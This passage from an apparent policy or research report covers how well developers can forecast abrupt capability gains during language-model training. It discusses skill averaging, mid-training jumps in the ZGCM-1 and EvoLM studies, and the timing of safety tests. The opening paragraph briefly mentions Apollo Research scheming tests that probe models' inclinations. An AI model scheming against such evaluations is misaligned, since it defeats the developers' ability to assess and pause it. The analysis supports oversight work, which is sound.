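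This study compares different models, not checkpoints of one run, so it doesn't measure how much warning a precursor would give during training. The architecture stays the same within a run, which might make the relationship between the two scores more regular. The scheming tests also depend partly on a model's inclinations, not only its capabilities. Apollo Research describes the analysis as less rigorous than a published paper. Still, if a precursor can't reliably rank finished models, a developer needs to validate it before using it to decide when to pause a run.

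### Whether broad abilities smooth out the jumps

One reply is that broad abilities, such as knowledge of biology or skill in programming, consist of many small skills. Even if a model learns each one abruptly, it learns them at different times, so its overall ability changes gradually. Suppose a test measures 1,000 equally weighted skills, and the model learns each at a random point in the run. In any given tenth of training, it will learn about 100 of them, with a standard deviation of about 9, so its score will rise by about 10 percentage points, give or take 1.

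Scores on broad benchmarks often rise gradually, with gains slowing as training continues. The ZGCM Team's *ZGCM-1* (2026) follows an open model with 7.4 billion parameters through 54 checkpoints of general pretraining. Its average score on MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, rose from 26% near the start to 48% at about 1 trillion tokens, 57% at 2.5 trillion and 60% near the end. Each figure averages five checkpoints, which would make a sudden jump look more gradual. Scores in mathematics and coding fluctuated more, partly because some of those tests had only 50 items, so one item was worth 2 percentage points.

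The argument holds only if the model acquires the small skills independently. If 300 of the 1,000 depended on the same component, such as the copying circuit, the total would jump by 30 points when that component formed. An average over many skills also gives no information about a rare skill that the test barely covers. The Frontier Model Forum notes that models with similar general scores can differ in narrow areas that matter for risk.

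The argument fails completely for a task that requires every one of its component skills. Suppose a task needs 20 skills, which arrive independently at random points in the run. Halfway through, the model will have about ten of them but still be unable to do the task. The last skill has an even chance of arriving in the final 3.4% of training. The gap between the last two skills averages 4.8% of the run, or about 5 days in a 100-day run. A developer who tracked every skill and raised an alarm when only one was missing would usually not have time to finish a two-week assessment before the model could do the task.

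So averaging supports forecasts of general ability, which matters for risk because a more capable model is better at most steps of a dangerous task. But averaging doesn't show that the success rate on a particular dangerous task will rise gradually. To conclude that, the developer would need evidence that no single component is decisive, or that the model can do the task in several different ways.

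### Breaks that the developer makes

Some of the largest changes in a run come from the training schedule. After general pretraining, many developers add a stage called mid-training, which uses a higher share of reasoning, instructions and other selected material, before they fine-tune the model to follow instructions. To see how ZGCM-1 developed through these stages, its developers briefly fine-tuned copies of successive checkpoints on the same examples and tested each one.

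| Test, after brief fine-tuning | End of general pretraining | End of mid-training |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 35.8% | 74.1% |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 43.3% | 73.8% |
| IFEval Strict (following instructions) | 29.6% | 72.6% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 44.2% | 72.6% |

General pretraining used about 4.2 trillion tokens, and mid-training added only 0.6 trillion, or 14%. The developers ran another mathematics test, Minerva Math, on the checkpoints without fine-tuning, and its scores give a rough idea of what the earlier trend would have predicted. Late in general pretraining, they were rising by about 9 points per doubling of the data. Another 14% is about a fifth of a doubling, so the trend predicts a gain of about 2 points. The gain on MATH-500 was 38 points. The two tests aren't directly comparable, and Minerva Math had only 50 items, but neither is likely to explain so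 large a difference.

Part of the measured gain may come from how the developers tested. They trained the copy of the final checkpoint on three passes through the fine-tuning examples, and the earlier copies on two. Mid-training also included instruction data, which may have made the model easier to fine-tune. At the end of general pretraining, the model scored 44% on MMLU after brief fine-tuning, although its last few checkpoints had averaged 60% without any. The fine-tuned scores at that stage may have understated what the model knew, in which case some of the later rise was a recovery from that drop.

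Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) report a better-controlled comparison in *EvoLM*. They took a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 160 billion tokens of educational web text and trained some copies on another 50 billion tokens, mostly or entirely about mathematics. After identical fine-tuning, the model without the extra training solved 6% of a set of school mathematics problems. Copies given only mathematics in the extra training solved 19%, and those also given a small share of web text solved up to 21%.

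The copies with the extra stage also trained for longer, but that alone probably doesn't explain the gain. In a related comparison where every model had the mathematics stage, increasing general pretraining from 80 to 320 billion tokens raised mathematics accuracy (by majority vote over 16 answers) only from 15% to 17%. A forecaster who had seen only the effect of more web text would have expected little further improvement.

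Across runs with different amounts of mathematical text in the extra stage, accuracy rose gradually from about 5% with 2 billion tokens to 12% with 32 billion, then levelled off. Frequent tests during such a stage could therefore track the rise, even though no trend from the previous stage would have predicted it. The stage also affected later reinforcement learning, which sometimes made the model worse without the stage and tended to help more as the amount of mathematical text increased.

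The developer knows the date of such a break in advance, which is not the case for a spontaneous jump, so the EU code's option of using development stages as trigger points fits well here. However, a test at the end of the old stage is too early to show the effect, and waiting until the end of the new stage may be too late. The developer could instead run a small part of the new stage on a copy of the model, fine-tune the copy briefly and test it before committing to the full stage.

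Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which tends to improve the model, so a checkpoint from the middle of a run can score below what the same weights could soon achieve. Qi and colleagues avoided such checkpoints for this reason and trained a separate model to completion for each amount of data. That is too expensive for a frontier model, but a tester can briefly train a copy while lowering the learning rate, then test that copy. This adds to the delay before the developer can act. Without this step, though, the model may fail even an accurate test of a skill that a few more days of ordinary training would bring out.
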